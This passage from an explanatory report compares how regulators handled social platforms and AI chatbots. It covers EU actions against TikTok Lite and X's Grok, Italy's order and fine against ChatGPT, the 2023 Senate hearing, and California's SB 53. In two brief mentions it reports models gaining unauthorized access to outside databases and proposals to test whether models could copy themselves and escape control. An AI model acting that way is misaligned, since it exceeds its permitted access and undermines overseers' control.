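*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the TikTok findings, and Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules* covers the July finding against Meta. In the scam case, the European Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 but did not reach a preliminary finding until 3 December (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to the Commission, Meta had left the risk largely unchanged through four annual assessments.

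The audits also have limited force. Scott and Jahangir report that Pornhub's auditor rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, and that the company again refused to verify ages across the site.

The act now also covers AI products. On 31 August 2026 the Commission put ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the extra duties, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*. ChatGPT was three years and nine months old. Facebook was 19 when it came under the same duties, mostly because the law did not exist sooner.

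### Britain and Australia

Britain left the EU in 2020 and wrote its own law. The government set out its plan in April 2019, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. The act covers nearly every service on which users can share material, whatever its size. Each service must assess the risk that people will use it for illegal purposes, reduce that risk, and protect children from harmful content such as pornography and material promoting suicide. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The duties on illegal content began on 17 March 2025 and those on children's safety on 25 July.

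Ofcom's first fines were against smaller companies. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for information, and that December it fined AVS, a pornography company, £1 million for inadequate age checks. It began investigating X in January 2026.

On paper, Australia went further than Europe or Britain. In November 2024 its parliament passed a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, about a week after the government introduced the bill. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take "reasonable steps" to keep younger children from holding accounts. Companies that systematically fail to do so face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, but the law does not penalise children or their parents.

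Platforms closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks of the ban, but children's habits changed much less. Six months in, a study found that 85 percent of Australians aged 12 to 15 still used social media (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*). Some of that use may be lawful, since the act bans accounts and not viewing, but a figure so high suggests that many children kept an account or opened another. On 27 June 2026 the government announced that it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million (Irish Sun, *Australia toughens enforcement of youth social media ban*). Its bill would also let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*).

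| Law | Passed | Main duties in force | After Facebook's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's NetzDG | June 2017 | 1 January 2018 | 13 years 11 months |
| Digital Services Act (very large platforms) | October 2022 | End of August 2023 | 19 years 6 months |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | October 2023 | 17 March 2025 | 21 years 1 month |
| Australia's minimum age | November 2024 | 10 December 2025 | 21 years 10 months |

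The main duties in these laws took effect six to 17 months after passage, so nearly all of the delay came before the vote. Australia's week of debate suggests that a parliament can move quickly once it has decided to legislate.

### TikTok Lite and the duty to assess before launch

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess risks every year and also "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022). The platform must then send its report to the Commission, but it does not have to wait for an answer before launching. Britain's act similarly requires a service to assess the effect of any significant change to its design before making it.

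The Commission first enforced the clause against TikTok Lite, a separate version of the app that appeared in France and Spain in spring 2024. Its Rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking them, following creators, inviting friends and logging in daily. Users could exchange the points for gift cards from companies such as Amazon, or for virtual coins to send to creators. Only adults could earn rewards, but the Commission worried about the programme's addictive effect on children as well as adults.

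TikTok had launched the programme without sending in an assessment. The Commission demanded one within 24 hours, and TikTok missed the deadline, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. The case then moved quickly:

| Date in 2024 | Days from the start of proceedings | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | About 3 weeks before | TikTok Lite launches in France and Spain |
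| 17 April | 5 days before | The Commission demands the risk assessment |
| 22 April | 0 | The Commission opens proceedings and warns that it intends to suspend the rewards |
| 24 April | 2 | TikTok suspends the rewards itself |
| 22 July | 91 | TikTok offers to withdraw them from the EU for good |
| 5 August | 105 | The Commission makes that offer legally binding |

The launch date comes from *Retrait du programme TikTok Lite au sein de l’Union européenne* (2024), by the French media regulator Arcom, but AFP's *TikTok suspends rewards programme after EU probe* (2024) puts the launch in March. On either date, the programme ran for only a few weeks. The case was the first that the Commission closed under the act, according to its *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024). Besides promising to withdraw the programme permanently, TikTok promised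 not to launch another one to get around the withdrawal. If it breaks either promise, the Commission can fine it without proving that the rewards are harmful.

TikTok never admitted a breach. It argued that it did not need to do an assessment because its preliminary analysis had concluded that the programme should not have a critical impact. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 5 sierpnia 2024 r* (2024), a summary of the decision, sets out this argument and the Commission's contrary view that rewards for spending time on the app were likely to encourage compulsive use. The settlement left the dispute without a ruling. One weakness of the clause is that the company makes the first judgment on whether its own feature is risky enough to need an assessment. The Commission has since limited this discretion slightly by stating that it expects a report before TikTok launches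 any feature that directly rewards use.

A proper assessment would not have stopped the launch, since TikTok could have submitted its report and released the programme the same day. TikTok acted because of the threat of suspension. The Commission's task was also easier because the programme was a new feature in two countries, which TikTok could switch off without changing its main app.

The same clause faced a harder test from 26 January 2026, when the Commission began investigating whether X had assessed the risks of Grok, an AI chatbot, before building its functions into the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual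 images of children at 23,000 or more. X's three annual risk reports had never assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it. The investigation was still open more than ten months after it began, whereas TikTok had suspended its rewards within two days.

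### Threads

Meta launched Threads, its rival to Twitter, on 5 July 2023 in more than 100 countries, including the United States and Britain, but not in the EU. Threads opened in the EU, a market of 448 million people, on 14 December, 162 days later, according to SiliconANGLE's *X rival Threads launches in EU after overcoming regulatory challenges* (2023).

A Meta spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the reason was "upcoming regulatory uncertainty". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, cited "complexities with complying with some of the laws coming into effect next year" (Newsio, 2023). Neither named a law, but most observers thought they meant the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest technology companies. *Threads already has over 30 million users* (Meyer, 2023) explains that the act bars these companies from combining personal data across their main services without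 the user's explicit consent. This was an obvious problem for Threads, which relied on people's Instagram accounts.

However, that rule did not yet bind Meta when Threads launched in the EU. The Commission brought the company under the act in September 2023 and gave it six months to comply, so the ban on combining data did not apply to Meta until March 2024, almost three months after Threads opened. Meta had made some changes by the launch, including letting Europeans browse Threads without a profile.

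The EU's general privacy law, the GDPR, already applied in July, and the day before the launch the Court of Justice had narrowed the grounds on which Meta could combine people's data for advertising without their consent. But the Irish privacy regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, issued no order. Its deputy commissioner said only that Meta had reported "no plans" for an EU launch at present, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Threads App Launch Postponed in EU Amid Data Privacy Concerns*. Meta did launch on the first day in Britain, which had kept a privacy law very close to the GDPR but was outside the Digital Markets Act. This suggests that the Digital Markets Act was the main cause of the EU delay, though Meta may also have wanted to show Europeans what they would lose under strict rules.

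Meta chose the delay, so it does not count as a hold on release. It still kept a whole platform out of the EU for more than five months, a bigger effect on a launch than the Commission's formal case against TikTok Lite had.

### The three dates

| Milestone | Date | After MySpace's launch | After Facebook's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formal attention (European Commission task force) | April 2008 | 4 years 8 months | 4 years 2 months |
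| First binding duty in force (Germany) | 1 January 2018 | 14 years 5 months | 13 years 11 months |
| First hold on release (TikTok Lite Rewards) | 5 August 2024 | 21 years | 20 years 6 months |

Europe began to address social platforms almost two years after the US Congress did, but it adopted binding rules for them more than eight years before the first general federal duty. The hold came five months before the American ban on TikTok and covered much less.

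Counting narrower measures would give earlier dates. From July 2015 an Australian commissioner could order large platforms to remove posts that bullied a particular child. If that counts as the first duty, it came 11 years and 5 months after Facebook's launch. In January 2021 Italy's privacy regulator temporarily barred TikTok from handling the data of users whose age the company had not established. If that order counts as a hold, the first hold came 16 years and 11 months after Facebook's launch, although TikTok stayed open to everyone else. The same regulator acted against ChatGPT four months after its launch.

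## Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT and other stops under privacy law

On 30 March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's launch, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users and reopened it on 28 April. No Western government had taken a leading chatbot offline before.

### The order

The authority, known as the Garante, enforces the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, in Italy. Its order, published in English translation as Garante Privacy's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), lists four faults:

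- OpenAI gave no privacy information to users or to other people whose data it had collected.
- It had no adequate legal basis for using personal data to train its algorithms.
- ChatGPT's statements about people were not always accurate.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its own terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over.

Ten days earlier, a data breach had let some users see the titles of other users' conversations, according to PPC Land (2026). *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) describes the breach and heavy press coverage as the background to the inquiry, but the order cites only the press coverage.

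The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order alone. The authority's rules allow this when a matter is too urgent to wait for the four-member board, but such an order lapses unless the board ratifies it within 30 days. The board ratified it on 8 April. In a message that Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list, the Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino objected that the order gave no reason for the urgency. His objection was fair, since ChatGPT had been public for four months and most of the faults dated from its first day.

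The order prohibited OpenAI from processing personal data, but did not explicitly require it to shut ChatGPT down. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing their account details and whatever they type, so OpenAI had little choice but to block Italian users. The block did not remove Italians' data from the material OpenAI had already used to train its models, and those models kept running for everyone else.

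### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April, and its managers spoke with the Garante's board by video two days later. On 11 April the board set nine conditions, listed in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April, which meant that it had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, including the data of people who had never used ChatGPT
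- show its privacy notice to Italian users when they signed up or first returned
- let both users and non-users object to the use of their data for training
- correct false information that ChatGPT produced about a person, or erase the data if correction was technically impossible
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data
- ask Italian users their age and turn away anyone who gave an age under 18

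The fifth point reflects the GDPR's basic rule that a company needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent or a contract, to process personal data. The Garante told OpenAI to rely either on consent or on "legitimate interest", which requires a company to weigh its own needs against people's rights.

The other two conditions had later deadlines. By 15 May, OpenAI had to run a publicity campaign in the Italian media, and by 31 May it had to submit a plan for a proper age-verification system. According to Garante Privacy's press release *ChatGPT* (2023), the case would no longer be urgent once OpenAI had met the first seven conditions.

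OpenAI reopened the service two days before the deadline, telling Fortune (2023) that it had "addressed or clarified the issues". It had expanded its privacy policy and added a form that let people ask it not to train on their data. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI offered the form to all its European users, so the order had some effect outside Italy. The new age check was weaker because it relied on the age users gave, and children could lie, as they had long done on social platforms.

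None of the conditions concerned what the model could do. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much more capable model, 16 days before the order, but the Garante did not ask whether it could help someone write malware or make a weapon. The Garante could have issued the same order against a far weaker chatbot with the same privacy faults.

### Why Italy did not need a new law

The GDPR began to apply in May 2018, four and a half years before ChatGPT launched. It covers companies anywhere in the world that offer services to people in the EU and handle their personal data. Article 58 lets a national authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". A company that ignores such an order faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and Italian law adds criminal penalties.

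OpenAI's lack of a recognised European base also helped the Garante. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's authority, which leads for the others. If a company has no such base, each national authority can act on its own territory. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the order, but the Irish regulator did not recognise it as the company's European base until 15 February 2024.

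An existing law does not guarantee quick action. The EU's 1995 privacy directive was in force when Facebook launched, yet no European authority ever closed Facebook. The directive gave regulators less power over foreign companies than the GDPR later did, and it set no common scale of fines. By the time the GDPR replaced it, the largest platforms were based in Ireland, so the Irish regulator took the lead in overseeing them.

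The Garante also moved unusually quickly compared with its peers. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations of ChatGPT in spring 2023. They were enforcing the same law, but only the Italian authority took the service offline.

### The fine and the Rome judgment

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned, and in a decision dated 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It announced the decision on 20 December, and Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR. The Garante concluded that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis, had told users too little, had no system for checking ages and had not reported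 the March 2023 breach to the Garante. It also found that OpenAI had never run the publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023. The campaign fell due after ChatGPT was back online, when the Garante had lost some of its leverage.

OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), deals only with who had the authority to decide and leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law.

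The Garante had opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, twenty days before the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's subsidiary. It sent Ireland the breaches it considered still under way and kept those it considered finished, arguing that nobody could have been the lead authority when they occurred. The judge rejected this split for two reasons:

1. A 2019 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, provides that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. The Garante's final decision came almost nine months after the recognition.
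2. To separate finished breaches from continuing ones, an authority would have to examine the substance of the case before anyone knew whether it had the right to hear it.

The Garante had relied on a passage describing the opinion as "mainly" about continuing breaches. The judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only".

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the case next. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, expects the Irish regulator to take it over. AI Regulation's *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had a recognised Irish base, in which case no authority could punish it. The article warns that other companies could exploit this gap. About a dozen European authorities are investigating the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which has no base in the EU. On the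 Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could avoid a fine by opening an office there and having it recognised a month before the fine is issued. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the question.

The judge annulled only the 2024 decision, not the order that took ChatGPT offline. The judge also recognised an exception in Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets a national authority impose urgent measures for up to three months on a company whose lead authority is in another country. Italy could therefore still temporarily stop a chatbot whose developer is based in Ireland if it could show that the case was urgent.

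### Other orders and delays

The Garante had issued a similar order eight weeks before the one against ChatGPT. On 2 February 2023 it told Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that Replika had no real age check, gave children sexually inappropriate replies and could harm emotionally fragile people. By then Replika had been open to the public for more than five years, so Italy was quick only if its response is measured from ChatGPT's release. The Garante suspended the order in June, subject to conditions, and fined Luka €5 million in 2025.

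The Garante's order against DeepSeek was the fastest. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and on 28 January the Garante asked what personal data the company's chatbot collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante blocked the service on 30 January, ten days after R1's release. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. It covers DeepSeek's own service but not the copies of R1 that anyone can download.

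Other launches came late even though no regulator had issued an order. Google opened Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, in 180 countries and territories on 10 May 2023 but left out the EU. On 13 June the Irish regulator disclosed that Google had planned to launch in the EU that week but had not given the regulator a data-protection assessment. Google postponed the launch until 13 July, when it added privacy controls and promised the regulator a report after three months. The regulator's questions can account for the last 30 days of the 64-day gap, but Google had chosen to leave out the EU in May, before the questions became public.

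Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, took longer to reach Europe. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta then said it could not launch Meta AI in Europe for the time being, because without local data the product would be "second-rate". It launched a limited version on 20 March 2025, two months before it resumed the training. The launch evidently did not depend on the disputed data, so at least part of the delay was Meta's own choice, as with Threads.

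| Service | Authority | Period | Length | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Italy | February to June 2023 | About 4½ months | Order |
| ChatGPT | Italy | 30 March to 28 April 2023 | 29 days | Order |
| Bard | Ireland | 13 June to 13 July 2023 | 30 days | Google postponed its launch after questions |
| Meta AI | Ireland | 14 June 2024 to 20 March 2025 | 279 days | Meta held back its launch after a request about training |
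| DeepSeek | Italy | From 30 January 2025 | More than 13 months by March 2026 | Order |
| DeepSeek | South Korea | 15 February to 28 April 2025 | 72 days | DeepSeek suspended downloads on the regulator's advice |

The line between an order and a choice is less sharp than it appears in the table, because a company that ignored the Irish regulator's questions risked a formal ban. In August 2024 the regulator went further and asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. Cross-Border Data Forum calls this the first time any lead authority had used such powers over AI. X gave up the practice for good, and the court case ended in September, with Grok available to Europeans throughout.

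Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, after users had it produce sexual images of real people. Malaysia blocked it a day later, and the Philippines did so in mid-January. Indonesia restored access after 22 days, Malaysia after 12 and the Philippines after about a week. Indonesia and Malaysia acted under their rules on online content, not privacy law. The Irish regulator opened a GDPR inquiry into the images in February but did not order a stop.

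In July 2026 the Garante fined the company behind Character.AI €158,000. The service lets users, including minors, chat with invented characters. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists the faults as poor privacy information, a late risk assessment and weak safeguards for children. The Garante had found very similar faults in Replika.

### Costs and benefits for users

Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister of Italy, called the order against ChatGPT disproportionate. Critics argued that Italians lost a useful tool for a month and mainly got longer privacy notices in return.

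The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tried to measure the loss by comparing the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Searches for tools that hide a user's location rose sharply, which suggests that many people got around the block. But in a later study of over 36,000 users, the economists found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The ban therefore probably harmed programmers only slightly, and not all of them. The studies did not cover people who used ChatGPT for other purposes.

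The Garante replied that it did not want to hamper AI's development but that companies had to follow the EU's privacy rules, Fortune reported. Cross-Border Data Forum, which is otherwise scathing about European enforcement, credits the order with changing a product that had hundreds of millions of users. It argues that OpenAI and other AI companies would not have voluntarily set up European offices or published privacy policies for Europe. That may be too strong, since OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary before the order, but the opt-out form and the age check appeared within weeks of it.

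The benefits are harder to see in the later penalties. By March 2026, three years after the order, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, and the Rome court had annulled the only fine. The Garante has since removed the text of its decision imposing that fine from its website. The notice left in its place, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), describes the removal as temporary.

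## Congress and the states, from the May 2023 hearing to California's SB 53

The United States had no general privacy law like the one that let Italy take ChatGPT offline, so Congress began by debating what kind of law to write. On 16 May 2023, 167 days after ChatGPT's launch and 18 days after its return to Italy, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI.

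### What the witnesses proposed

Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, opened the hearing with a recording that imitated his voice. Software had cloned the voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He said Congress had failed on social media and named Section 230 as a mistake not to repeat. He wanted the law to require AI companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access.

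John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman, whose company had the most popular AI product, proposed a system of prior approval. A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves and escape their developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results.

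But Altman did not want the license to apply yet. When Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not imagine a workable licensing scheme, he answered that the models of the day did not need one. He wanted it for later systems closer to artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that can do most of what people can do. His plan would not have delayed OpenAI's release of GPT-4, its newest model, in March 2023.

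Marcus wanted a review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new drugs. A developer would have to argue that a product's benefits outweighed its harms, and outside scientists would examine that argument before widespread release. If a company planned to offer something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." He also wanted an agency that could recall products after launch. Unlike Altman's license, Marcus's review would have covered chatbots like those already on the market.

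Montgomery argued for "precision regulation", which means setting rules for particular uses of AI according to their risk, rather than for the technology itself. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pressed her, she said she did not think the country needed a new agency, though some tools might need a license. She feared that creating one would delay action on present risks that existing regulators could handle. Christopher Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed.

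Graham favored licensing AI and compared it to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a license. Durbin, however, was not sure the government could respond quickly or with enough expertise. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might damage it by regulating it.

### Why the hearing came so soon

Regret over social media shaped much of what the senators said. Coons warned that Congress must not act as late on generative AI as it had on social media, and Graham got the witnesses to agree that people harmed by AI should be able to sue. But regret does not explain why the hearing came in May 2023, because senators were already unhappy with the platforms when OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, and they held no comparable hearing then.

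The companies' attitude made the hearing easier to hold. Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them." Blumenthal praised Altman for speaking openly about the dangers, whereas in 2006 members of the House had accused MySpace of failing children. Yet Montgomery noted that IBM had been asking for regulation for years, and its requests had not produced a hearing like this one. A leading company also had an obvious commercial reason to support licensing, since smaller rivals would find a license harder to obtain.

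Sudden public interest best explains why the hearing took place in May 2023. Several senators or their staffs had tried ChatGPT. Amy Klobuchar's office had asked it to write a tweet for voters facing long lines at a Minnesota polling place, and the tweet gave them a made-up address to go to. In March, more than a thousand researchers and executives had signed an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Interest in the Senate also extended beyond one subcommittee, as Alex Padilla of California had to divide his time on 16 May between this hearing and another committee's hearing on AI in government.

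### Is social media the right comparison?

Altman told Klobuchar that it was tempting to think about AI in terms of social media, but that "this is not social media." He said that a person uses ChatGPT alone and can check or change its text before passing it on, though he conceded that the text could then spread through social media.

ITIF, a Washington think tank that usually opposes new regulation of technology, makes a broader objection. Its *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* disputes the assumption that early rules would have made social media better. Some people want platforms to remove more harmful material, others want them to remove less to protect free speech, and even people who share a goal often disagree about the means. ITIF adds that regulation can backfire, citing a law against online sex trafficking that put sex workers in danger. It also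 argues that nobody in 2004 could have predicted what platforms would become, that nobody can predict what AI will do in 20 years, and that regulating AI too early could cost the United States a great deal of money and help China.

The 2006 bill on social networking, which misjudged the main danger to children, supports ITIF's point about foresight.

ITIF's main example also counts against waiting, though. ITIF says Congress should have passed a national privacy law years ago but is still deadlocked, partly over whether individuals may sue and whether federal law should override state laws. Twenty years of experience with platforms did not settle those disputes. The argument for waiting also applies less to some kinds of rules than to others. Lawmakers need to know which material is harmful before they can tell companies what to remove, but they need much less foresight to make companies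 publish test results, and those results may provide some of the missing knowledge.

### From licensing to a road map

On 8 September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law. An independent body would license the developers of advanced general-purpose models, and Congress would make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI companies. The framework, which remained an outline, went further than Altman's plan because it named GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a license.

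Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee work was too slow for AI. He held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, between September and December 2023. At the first, he asked attendees including Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. Hawley stayed away and objected that the country's largest technology companies were advising Congress in private.

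Schumer and three other senators published the results as a road map on 15 May 2024, one day short of a year after the hearing. They called for spending at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense. They also asked Senate committees to work out what circumstances would justify requiring models to be evaluated before release. Altman had proposed mandatory tests a year earlier.

In 2023, safety was a leading concern for many policymakers and developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. By 2025, the federal government was more worried that regulation would hold back American companies in their race with China. State legislatures kept working on AI regulation, and California's legislature mattered most because most of the leading American developers are based there.

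### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. It defined "critical harm" as mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million or something comparably grave, and gave developers duties at each stage:

- Before training a model, they had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and make sure they could shut it down completely.
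- Before releasing it, they had to assess whether it could cause or help cause critical harm.
- They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
- After release, they had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

The ban on releasing a dangerous model could have stopped a launch. Each developer would have judged its own model without needing an official's approval, but the state attorney general could have asked a court to block a release. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

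OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for licensing, a stricter requirement. The two positions are compatible in principle, since he had asked for a federal agency, but Congress was not close to creating one when OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

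The legislature passed SB 1047 that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also asked a group of experts to advise the state. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they completed the following June, recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

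### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was much lighter. It left out SB 1047's procedures before training, annual audits, shutdown requirement and fines based on computing costs, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Lawfare calls it the first state law specifically aimed at advanced AI systems.

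The law kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and a company that trains a model above it is a "frontier developer". One with annual revenue above $500 million is also a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties. The main provisions are:

- *Safety framework.* A large developer must publish a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and it must follow that document. Catastrophic risk means a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
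- *Transparency report.* Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified model before or at the same time as it releases the model. A large developer must include its assessments of catastrophic risk and say whether outside evaluators took part.
- *Internal use.* A large developer must send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company, normally every three months.
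- *Incidents.* A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.
- *Enforcement.* The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

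None of these provisions lets California decide when a model is released. A company can publish its transparency report and release the model at the same time, and no official has to read the report first. The law does not prohibit the release even if the report describes a serious danger. While the bill was pending, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that developers only had to explain "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risks and did not have to meet any particular standard.

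The report may not add much work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that developers comply if they already include the required information in a system card, the technical document many companies publish with a new model.

SB 53 could still delay a release in one indirect way. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that could help build a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place. Before 2026, the company could break that promise without legal consequences, but now the state can seek a penalty. The company may still change the promise, though for a major change it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

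The state can also enforce such a promise only if it finds out that the company broke it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, says the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough."

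The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, examined the law's first year in November 2026. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's modest demands in *Trust but Verify*. They describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and too late, much like Collingridge's, and see disclosure as a way to collect evidence for later rules. The need had grown by the time they wrote, because models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

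They also conclude that much depends on decisions California still had to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks must be and which incident reports to examine first. They argue that the state needs more capacity to evaluate models, must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and has to prepare for AI that automates AI research. The law has therefore done more so far to secure companies' disclosures than to give the state the means to check them.

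California acted much more quickly on AI than on social media. SB 53 took effect three years and one month after ChatGPT's launch, while the state's reporting rule for large social media companies came almost 20 years after Facebook's launch. The comparison is fairly close because both are disclosure duties.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. As passed, the bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

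Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and replaced most of the text with duties modeled on SB 53, including publishing a transparency report by the time a model is released. They cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, shorter than SB 53's, and created an office to oversee developers. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

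| Bill | Main duty at release | Could it keep a model from the public? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Publish a transparency report | No | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Replaced by amendment |
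| RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a transparency report | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Outside audits met similar resistance. CSIS reports that California legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, and that New York dropped one from the RAISE Act. Illinois kept a mandatory outside evaluation in SB 315, approved in 2026. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed while those closer to existing industry practice became law. The states could act so quickly partly because the laws that passed required little of the largest companies beyond what they had already promised.

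### Attempts to override the state laws

In May 2025, Republicans in the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not reasonably follow 50 different sets of rules. Forty state attorneys general objected that the ban would leave people unprotected, because there was no federal law to replace the state ones.

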